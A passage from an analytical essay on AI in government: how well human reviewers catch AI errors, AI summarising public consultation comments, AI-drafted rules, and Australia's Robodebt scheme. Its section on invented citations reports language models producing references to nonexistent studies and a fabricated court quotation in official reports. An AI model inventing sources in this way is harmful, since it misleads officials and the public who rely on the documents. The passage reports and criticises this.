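Review lowers the weaker system's error rate from 10% to 8%, but the same reviewer, with the same skill, raises the better system's error rate from 1% to 5.3%. This is because 10,000 outputs from the better system contain only 100 errors for her to find and 9,900 correct outputs that she might wrongly change.

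Review improves accuracy only when the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. This happens when *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 7% for this reviewer. She would improve on the better system only if she overturned fewer than about one in 150 of its correct outputs. An agency that upgrades its software but doesn't change its review process could therefore make more mistakes than the software would alone.

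The agency might not notice this from its override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change. With the better system, reviewers override 560 outputs, and 495 of those overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. The override rate is 5.6%, which might look like healthy scepticism.

The formula holds *c* and *f* fixed, but Wolfe's result suggests that *c* would fall as errors became rarer, and *f* might fall too if reviewers stopped objecting to anything. The formula also counts all errors equally, although someone wrongly refused a benefit can lose her home, while a wrongly granted benefit costs the state some money. A reviewer who looked only at refusals might therefore be worth having even if she increased the total number of errors. Apart from accuracy, a reviewer is useful because a tribunal can question her.

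### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a system's advice despite available evidence that the advice is wrong. Selective adherence means following the advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes or prior beliefs. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

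In the first study, 605 participants assessed teachers. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias. This shows only that calling the source an algorithm did not give the advice extra weight. People could still have followed bad advice from both sources too readily.

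The second experiment, with 904 participants, again found no automation bias. The researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and this pattern did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, which was then recent news, had made officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Civil servants might differ from the public anyway, or they might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal was the reason, the effect could wear off.

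Selective adherence would be a problem even if reviewers caught plenty of errors overall, because it implies that *c* depends on who the claimant is. An official might question a surprising refusal when the applicant seems reliable, but accept an identical refusal when the applicant is from a group she already suspects. She would sincerely believe that she had used her own judgement, and her average catch rate would look respectable, but the errors she missed would fall mostly on that group.

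### Whether explanations and citations help

One remedy is to show reviewers more of the basis for the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a language-model assistant that looks up medical sources and cites them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations. They also rated whether each citation supported the answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

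The citations seem to have contributed to both kinds of change. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases (92%) otherwise.

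Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random, so these comparisons can't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources generously. The groups of 25 and 23 cases are also small. Even so, the pattern is worrying for any agency that treats citations as a safeguard, because physicians most often missed the errors that appeared to have a source.

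Going by the rates that Chanda and colleagues report, CORA was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. The physicians' final accuracy across all questions was 82.6%. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but the physicians may well have done worse with CORA than CORA alone, as the formula predicts for a fairly accurate system.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of openness. They asked 240 people online to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more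 likely to be right. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not affect participants' decisions.

The experiment was a little unfair to its participants, since agreement between two sources is often a good sign in real life. But in a benefits office, it can mislead. A caseworker may find it reassuring that the risk score and the AI summary both support refusal, even though both are based on the same file and a hospital letter missing from it would distort both.

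Written explanations improved accuracy in the used-car experiment, apparently because they made people follow advice that was usually right. But Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but adding an explanation didn't improve it further.

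Reviewers may struggle to learn from experience which systems deserve their trust unless they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the model that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

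The questions were deliberately difficult, the participants in at least the first experiment were undergraduates, and five conversations is little time to learn. But a benefits caseworker often gets little more feedback than the participants who received none. If she wrongly confirms a refusal, the claimant may never appeal, and if the claimant does win an appeal months later, the decision may go to a different office.

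### Trials with judges, hotline staff and law students

Physicians and online volunteers differ from officials in ways that could skew the results in either direction. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, practising tutors who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers. Online samples may therefore exaggerate how much trained staff over-rely on AI. They may also understate it, because volunteers have no backlog and no manager pressing them to clear it.

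Medical and online experiments also use questions with known answers, whereas the question of whether a claimant with a back injury can do seated work may still be in dispute after a tribunal has ruled on it. Experiments can measure how often reviewers give the right answer, but not whether an official gave proper weight to what the claimant said, which is part of the official's legal duty. A session that lasts an afternoon also can't show how people review decisions after two years with the same system.

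Experiments inside public institutions are rare. One of the best was in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 of these hearings. In a randomly chosen half, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score, which a formula calculates from the person's age and criminal history.

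A decision counted as an error if it did not fit how the person would behave if released without bail. Nobody can observe that behavior when the judge decides otherwise, but random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate the difference in error rates. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, to about 75%, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. The judge was often right to disagree, since following the recommendation every time would have tended to produce worse decisions, mainly by imposing bail on more people who posed no problem.

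Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI advice to judges in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when doing so makes decisions better or worse. Automation bias does not look like the main problem in these courts. But nearly all the evidence is American, and the tools are mostly traditional statistical ones that give the judge a number or a category. A language model can also give arguments for its answer. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, so a judge who disregards a risk score might be more receptive to a model's well-written draft.

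Some officials do catch a tool's mistakes in live use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the tool advising them showed some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow its advice when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They also had their own information about each case. The study relied on an accidental error rather than a randomized trial, but it covered real decisions by the staff responsible for making them.

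The rest of the Los Angeles study is the closest trial to AI-assisted government review. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, to check each legal requirement in a debt case. The model first picks out relevant quotations and tables, and software discards any that it cannot find in the court file. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, with links to the passages. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, half of them with the assistant and half without.

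Students with the assistant were, on average across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students working alone, and they took 26% less time. They did at least as well as the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although that advantage was not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases accepted a wrong recommendation where students working alone had answered correctly.

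Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Only 14 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a real defect in how the creditor had documented the balance owed. When students rejected a case on that ground, they were right 30% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it. Careful people who look for rare defects will raise many mistaken objections, and a good assistant can reduce *f* as well as find what they overlooked.

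Citations worked better here than among the physicians, perhaps because the law students mostly had to check whether a particular fact was in the file. If the assistant reports that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, and highlights the sentence that gives the date, a student can confirm it in seconds. A dermatologist has to judge whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis for this patient, and the assistant can cite a relevant passage for the wrong conclusion.

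The trial does not show that the assistant would work in the court. The students were new to this kind of case and had up to ten minutes for each one, a printed guide and a checklist. Court staff have more experience and much less time. Worledge and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and want a more realistic trial next.

### Green's objection, and the conditions for useful review

Some critics think that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection to the software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Vendors and agencies avoid blame, and the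 official bears responsibility for a system that she did not choose and cannot inspect.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

The Los Angeles trial supports the view that human review works under the right conditions. Green's proposal is compatible with this view, since he would accept oversight that an agency has shown to work. The remaining disagreement is largely about what should happen when nobody has tested the oversight, which is usually the case. Green would not let the agency proceed, while most existing policies are based on the assumption that a reviewer is better than none. The arithmetic gives Green some support, because an untested reviewer of a fairly accurate system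 may be adding errors. But removing the reviewer without testing the system would be just as careless, since the agency would not know *e* either.

The Los Angeles trial provides good support for giving reviewers material they can check quickly against the original documents, at least for factual questions. The randomized experiments by Jones and colleagues support telling reviewers promptly whether they were right, but there is no evidence for this yet from any government office.

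Some evidence supports giving reviewers more time and making them answer for their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, and that a lighter mental load reduces automation bias. Both papers summarize other people's studies. Accountability could have the opposite effect in an agency that blames staff for overriding the system but never for following it.

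Asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's answer is popular but has had mixed results. The physicians who used CORA did this, and they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one group saw the model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The group's accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right, but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. This group showed less sign of over-reliance, but without the model's help it scored 25 points below the first group on the questions the model got right.

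The case for giving reviewers real authority to refuse rests mostly on common sense and on the hotline study, in which staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval to do so. These studies also don't show how to keep officials attentive when errors are very rare. Agencies could plant errors in the queue to keep reviewers alert, but officials who no longer assess claims from scratch may also lose the skill to recognise a bad one.

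The disability claim meets few of these conditions. The caseworker has a long queue and no reasons for the score, and she rarely finds out whether she was right. Better citations would help her confirm a date or find the surgeon's letter. They would help her much less in deciding whether the claimant could sit at a desk for eight hours, because no sentence in the file settles it.

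## AI that summarises, sorts and drafts for officials

The caseworker in the disability claim could open the file and check a date. Officials who write general rules often cannot check their source material this way, because it may include 50,000 public comments. They rely on a summary, which AI increasingly produces.

Suppose the benefits agency proposes a rule that a gap of more than six months in a claimant's treatment records counts as evidence that she can work. It opens the proposal for public comment, as US law usually requires, and 50,000 people respond. AI groups the comments, summarises each group, and drafts the agency's replies and the final rule. Officials review its work at each stage.

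### From comments to final rule

DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, illustrates the grouping stage. The tool, also called Consult, estimates whether each response agrees with the proposal and generates a list of topics. It then merges similar topics, rewords any that imply a stance so that they sound neutral, and assigns responses to the remaining topics.

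Merging and rewording both remove detail. A comment arguing that the law forbids penalising people who can't afford a doctor could end up under "cost of treatment", next to thousands of comments that call the rule unkind. The officials who approve the topics could notice this only if they read the comments under that label.

The summary then leaves out most of the evidence. A clinic's figures on waiting times and an angry sentence about waiting times both become "respondents raised concerns about access to care". An official who receives only the summary could not see the difference between the two comments.

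When AI drafts the replies, it works from the objections in the summary. An objection missing from the summary gets no reply, and nobody inside the agency has a reason to look for the omission. The commenter will notice only when the agency publishes the final rule, and by then her main remedy is to sue. A hypothetical on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a housing agency that uses AI to write more individual replies than usual. The process looks more responsive, and the public may never learn that AI was involved.

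When a model drafts the rule itself, officials lose the record of the choices behind it. An official who writes "six months" has to choose that period, and she will probably remember why she rejected three months. A model fills in the number with the rest of the text, perhaps following a default its supplier set, and adds a justification that it may have produced after the fact. Experienced rule writers are the people most likely to question the number.

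Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a US federal appeals court's warning that "dependence on severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider public comments. They concede that the rule's limits are unclear. It would also be hard to use, because agencies usually keep internal summaries out of the record that a court reviews.

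### Three summaries in a row

Suppose the comments contain 100 material objections, meaning ones that could change the rule or that the agency has to answer. A contractor summarises the comments, the policy team summarises the contractor's report, and an adviser cuts that summary to one page for the head of the agency. If each summary keeps 90% of the objections in the text it summarises, 90 remain after the first, 81 after the second and about 73 after the third.

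At each of the three stages, a reviewer who checks the new summary against the text it was based on will find nine out of ten objections and probably approve it. Only a comparison of the last summary with the original comments would show that 27 objections are missing.

The calculation assumes that every objection is equally likely to survive. In practice, summaries tend to keep common or simple points. The first summary might then drop most of the objections that are likely to be lost, and later summaries would drop fewer. More than 73 objections could therefore survive overall, but those lost would be mostly rare and technical.

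The same thing can happen inside a single tool. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a language model first listed the themes and then assigned responses to them. The model did rather badly because it could not assign responses to themes it had missed at the start.

### Twelve comments out of 50,000

Suppose 12 of the 50,000 commenters, mostly legal aid lawyers, argue that a statute forbids the agency from counting missed treatment against people who could not afford it. If they are right, a court will strike the rule down however popular it is.

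These 12 comments are 0.024% of the total. If the agency looks only at topics that appear in at least 5% of comments, a topic needs 2,500 comments to qualify. The legal objection probably won't become its own topic anyway, because the tool will merge it with the 9,000 comments about the cost of treatment. The agency will reply that it considered affordability and still thinks the rule worthwhile. That is a reasonable answer to the 9,000 comments, but it doesn't address the claim that the agency has no power to make the rule.

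Ranking topics by size shows which views are common among the people who responded. In US rulemaking, however, the law generally neither requires nor allows agencies to weigh public opinion, according to a Brookings essay. Agencies want substantive and technical information from comments, and commenters are not a representative sample of the public. The British Department for Transport takes a similar view of its own consultations and encourages analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage.

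Some US tools nevertheless measure opinion. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses an AI agent to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. A count of opinions would treat the 12 lawyers the same as any other opponents.

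### What the British evaluations measured

The UK has published detailed evaluations of its tools. They mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the themes assigned by the tool that a human reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a reviewer tags a response with "cost" and "delay" and the tool tags it only with "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

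In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. The evaluation is by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult. The transport ministry has an equivalent tool called CAT.

| Test | Did people see the tool's themes first? | F1, tool and person | F1, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, main responses | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
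| Consult, campaign responses, first round | Yes | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Consult, campaign responses, second round | Yes | 0.86 | no figure |
| CAT, existing human-analysed data | No | 0.75 | no figure |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | no figure |

The Incubator for AI concludes from the first row that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But a reviewer who pressed "save" without reading anything would have agreed with Consult every time. The comparison with agreement between two people is also misleading. If two equally careful reviewers each change a different fifth of Consult's answers, each agrees with Consult 80% of the time but with the other reviewer only 60%. Consult scores higher because both reviewers started from its answers, whether or not those answers were good.

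The Department for Transport tested CAT with and without people seeing its output, and the score was much lower when they had not seen it. The two tests used different consultations and only 11 and 7 questions, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. CAT also found about 75% of the themes that people had found independently, compared with 90% of the themes that people settled on after reviewing its list.

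Consult's score on the campaign responses, which came through a third-party website, nearly doubled between two rounds of review. The increase could be due to revised themes or more lenient reviewers as much as to a better tool.

The Incubator for AI also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes. The corrections moved a theme by half a place on average, but this test left out every theme below 5%. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", meaning the response made a substantive point not on the list. The Incubator took this as reassurance that Consult missed no common theme, which is fair. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, which could easily include a rare legal objection.

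Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult's main fault was missing themes. They changed Consult's answers about equally often for respondents with and without a disability (27.0% and 27.6%). The median time per response was 19 seconds.

Another test used more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. That is 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. The announcement says Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison favours Consult because it only had to match one of the two groups.

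The water team also read responses from stakeholders in full. This sensible precaution might well catch an objection from a lawyers' association, but it would not catch the same objection from an individual. The UK government now has a waiting list for Consult and plans to offer it across government in 2027.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. It based the report on department records and interviews with six staff members, and the department did not respond to its request for comment. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel said "We want good enough" and wanted a complete draft within 30 days of the initial idea, with Gemini producing the first version in no more than 20 minutes.

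At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter reportedly said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He entered a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the actual regulatory text seemed to be missing. Another remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

An agency gives its reasons for a rule in the preamble. If the department treats the preamble as filler, it will have trouble explaining why it made its rules, whether officials or AI write them.

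It isn't clear how far the plan has gone. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. ProPublica did not identify the rule, so commenters would not recognise it as the AI-drafted one if it were published. Two senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the plan as something the department was "reportedly" doing.

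An earlier proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) went further, aiming to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. As Ascher and Lewis describe it, a person would have spent 12 minutes reviewing each proposal and 0.01 seconds on each comment. At that rate, the 50,000 comments on the treatment-gap rule would get a little over eight minutes in total. Ascher and Lewis note that the expected wave of rescissions had not arrived, and that other agencies promise more human involvement. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, says that people still supervise its AI sorting of comments.

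### AI in legislatures

Legislatures use AI too, although there is less evidence about how. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes what it calls the first law written entirely by AI, a 2023 city ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil, about replacing stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it had used ChatGPT. His colleagues could read and debate the full text, but he told them that AI had written it only after they had passed it.

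France's tax administration built a model called LLaMandement to summarise the thousands of amendments that members of parliament propose. Officials use the summaries to brief ministers for debates. A summary can leave out the operative wording of an amendment, such as an exception that changes who pays. The member who proposed the amendment is in the chamber when the minister replies and can object at once, but people who comment on a proposed rule don't have that opportunity.

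Schneier and Sanders also report that 20% of US state legislative staff said they used AI by the end of 2024, and another 40% were considering it. Schneier and Sanders would prefer legislators who draft bills with AI tools they control to legislators who depend on lobbyists. The comparison is reasonable because lobbyists have long supplied legislators with draft bills.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. In May 2025, a US presidential commission on children's health published a report, and the news site NOTUS found that it cited at least seven nonexistent studies. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as the author of a paper she had not written. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version, and the health department said the substance was unchanged. Officials did not confirm that anyone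 had used AI, although some web addresses in the references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's software.

Australia had a similar case that summer. The consultancy Deloitte had reviewed the system that automates penalties for jobseekers, under a government contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said the report's recommendations had not changed.

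Both institutions corrected the references and kept their conclusions. That may have been right if other evidence supported the conclusions. But if a dozen sources can be removed without changing any recommendation, the recommendations probably weren't based on them. Invented citations are also easier to catch than objections left out of a summary, because any reader can look up a citation.

### When fluent writing stops showing effort

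A well-argued comment is weaker evidence that its writer cares strongly once AI can help with the drafting. Suppose 1,000 people care strongly about a proposal and 20,000 care a little. When a good letter takes an afternoon to write, 300 of those who care strongly and 200 of the others send one, so 60% of the good letters come from people who care strongly. When AI cuts the work to two minutes, those numbers rise to 600 and 8,000. Real people still send all the letters, but only 7% come from people who care strongly.

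The effort it took to write to an agency was never a very fair signal, because it favoured people with education and spare time. AI may help a claimant who struggles with writing to make her case as well as a lawyer would. The agency then gets her argument but is less able to tell how much the issue matters to people.

Fake comments are a separate, older problem. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake. A single college student submitted 7.7 million of them. Software could detect much of this text because it was repetitive, but a language model can make every comment different. The Brennan Center has proposed letting agencies disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently. This would help with comments like the student's, but not with those from 8,000 real people who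 each spent two minutes on a submission. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that well-behaved models do not solve the problem, because a million reasonable submissions can still overwhelm an agency.

Agencies use AI to sort documents because they can't hire enough people to read them. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year and estimates that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days. Some consultations attract more than 100,000 responses. The US Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

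Sorting by size may encourage people to send more letters. If a campaign sends 3,000 differently worded letters out of a total of 50,000, its theme makes up 6% of the total and passes a 5% threshold. The 12 lawyers have no comparable way to get noticed unless they start a campaign too.

### Staff summaries leave things out too

Human analysts also sometimes read only a sample of the responses to larger consultations, according to the Department for Transport. Even when they read every response, they usually draw up their list of themes from a small share of them. The department's guidance recommends using 100 to 200. A random sample of 200 from the 50,000 comments has about a 5% chance of including any of the 12 legal objections. A coder who came across one later might raise it with a manager or code it as "cost of treatment".

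AI can at least process every response, and officials can ask it for something other than the biggest groups. A model told to find every comment that cites a statute might well pick out all 12 lawyers. CAT already looks for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". The human check on its themes instead aims for about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing.

In a discussion summarised in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation*, one participant suggested having AI categorise, filter and summarise public comments while people evaluate the arguments. This works only if the filter passes on the arguments that matter, so an agency would still have to test it.

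Publishing how comments were clustered could reveal more of the public's views than a staff summary does. If an agency published the comments and showed which topic each was assigned to, each of the 12 lawyers could look up where her comment went and complain before the rule became final. Anyone could also run a different tool on the same comments and compare the results. The code for Consult is already open source, but UK departments usually publish a summary of responses and not the responses themselves, so outsiders can inspect the code but cannot check how it sorted the responses to a particular consultation. In the United States, most comments on federal rules are public, but agencies usually don't publish how they grouped them.

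### A fair comparison

Neither British evaluation compares an AI summary with the staff summary it would replace. To make that comparison, lawyers and subject specialists could read every response to a closed consultation without AI and list the material objections. The evaluators would then add objections at known frequencies, such as 12, 120 and 1,200 in 50,000 responses.

Two teams would summarise the responses with the same number of staff hours, one in the usual way and the other with AI. Each official would read one summary, without knowing which team wrote it, and list the objections the agency had to answer. Evaluators would count how many of the material objections appeared on those lists, counting the rare ones separately. A third group could also get the published clusters and a few weeks to look for omissions, which would test the case for openness.

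Reading every response takes the most time, but it is feasible. At the 19 seconds that Consult's reviewers typically took, 50,000 responses would need about 264 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. Specialists looking for legal objections would need longer, perhaps several times as long. A government that expects to save 75,000 days a year could spare the time to do this for a few consultations before the 2027 rollout.

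## Rules that change without anyone deciding to change them

The benefits agency that wanted to count a six-month gap in treatment against claimants had to publish its proposal and answer the comments. The scoring system in the disability claim already counts such gaps against people, though nobody proposed that or could comment on it. An agency's software partly determines what its rules mean in practice, so a change to the software can change that meaning even if the statute and the published policy stay the same.

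### From caseworkers to designers

Few statutes are precise enough for a computer to apply. Suppose a law grants a disability benefit to anyone "unable to do substantial work". Somebody has to choose a threshold, such as treating any score below 40 as "unlikely to qualify". Somebody also has to decide which records reach the system automatically, perhaps hospital records but not letters from physiotherapists. If the agency uses a language model, somebody writes its prompt. A model told to "list weaknesses in the medical evidence" will produce a different case summary from one told to list the evidence on both sides.

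Each of these choices affects who gets the benefit, but none looks like a legal rule. The person who makes them may be a programmer or contractor who has never met a claimant.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how discretion passes from caseworkers to the people who design the software. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials such as caseworkers and police officers deal with the public directly and use their own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still handle cases, but a computer guides them through each one. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles nearly all the cases, and the remaining staff mostly maintain it or answer questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis thought this shift could reduce arbitrary treatment, but they worried that the designers'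 choices would escape democratic and legal control.

Software can have this effect without making the final decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* also applies the term to systems that recommend a decision, guide an official through the relevant law, or automate part of the fact-finding. If the fact-finding leaves out the physiotherapist's letter, even a conscientious official will apply the law to an incomplete file.

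### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme moved a policy into software in this way, with disastrous results. It used simple automation without machine learning. Its central rule was a division that anyone could do on paper, and officials were warned about it from the start. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview chapter.

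Australian law based income support on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so recipients had to declare their earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared these declarations with the earnings that employers reported to the tax office. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply details.

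Under Robodebt, the employer's figure was enough to create a debt. The department ran pilots in 2015 and launched the full online system in September 2016. It wrote to people about the discrepancy and told them to explain it online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and could add a 10% penalty.

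Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June she correctly declares no earnings and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Her employer reports the A$26,000 for the whole financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June, because it does not have to give more precise dates. Averaging that total over 26 fortnights gives earnings of A$1,000 in each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

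| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, January to June | A$550 | A$550 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

She owes nothing, but the system shows a debt of A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty. If she logged in and truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the system would use her answer to create the debt. The Commission found that people got no warning of this.

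If the employer had reported July to December as the period of work, averaging would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and produced no debt. The method was reliable only when the employer's dates were exact and the person earned the same amount every fortnight. In an Austaxpolicy article, an expert who wrote a report for the Commission considers steady earnings particularly unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

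The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it did not, for earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

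In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could expect most debts to be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

### How the rule got past Parliament

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told ministers that the scheme would need legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

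Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would assess income as before. The Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away. It also noted that a bill would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Parliament and the public would have objected, and the government avoided that argument by putting the rule into software.

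The rule changed partly through decisions people made. Officials chose averaging, and Cabinet approved a plan to recover money. But Parliament, which alone could change the statute, never considered whether to do so.

The problems became obvious within months. In late 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister in December 2016 and explained what was wrong with averaging. Ministers told critics that the system had not changed.

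Social Services then obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no statute or case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, pressed for the earlier advice. The department provided it but gave an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that he was satisfied the debts were accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

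Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018, an outside law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Social Services neither had the draft completed nor acted on it.

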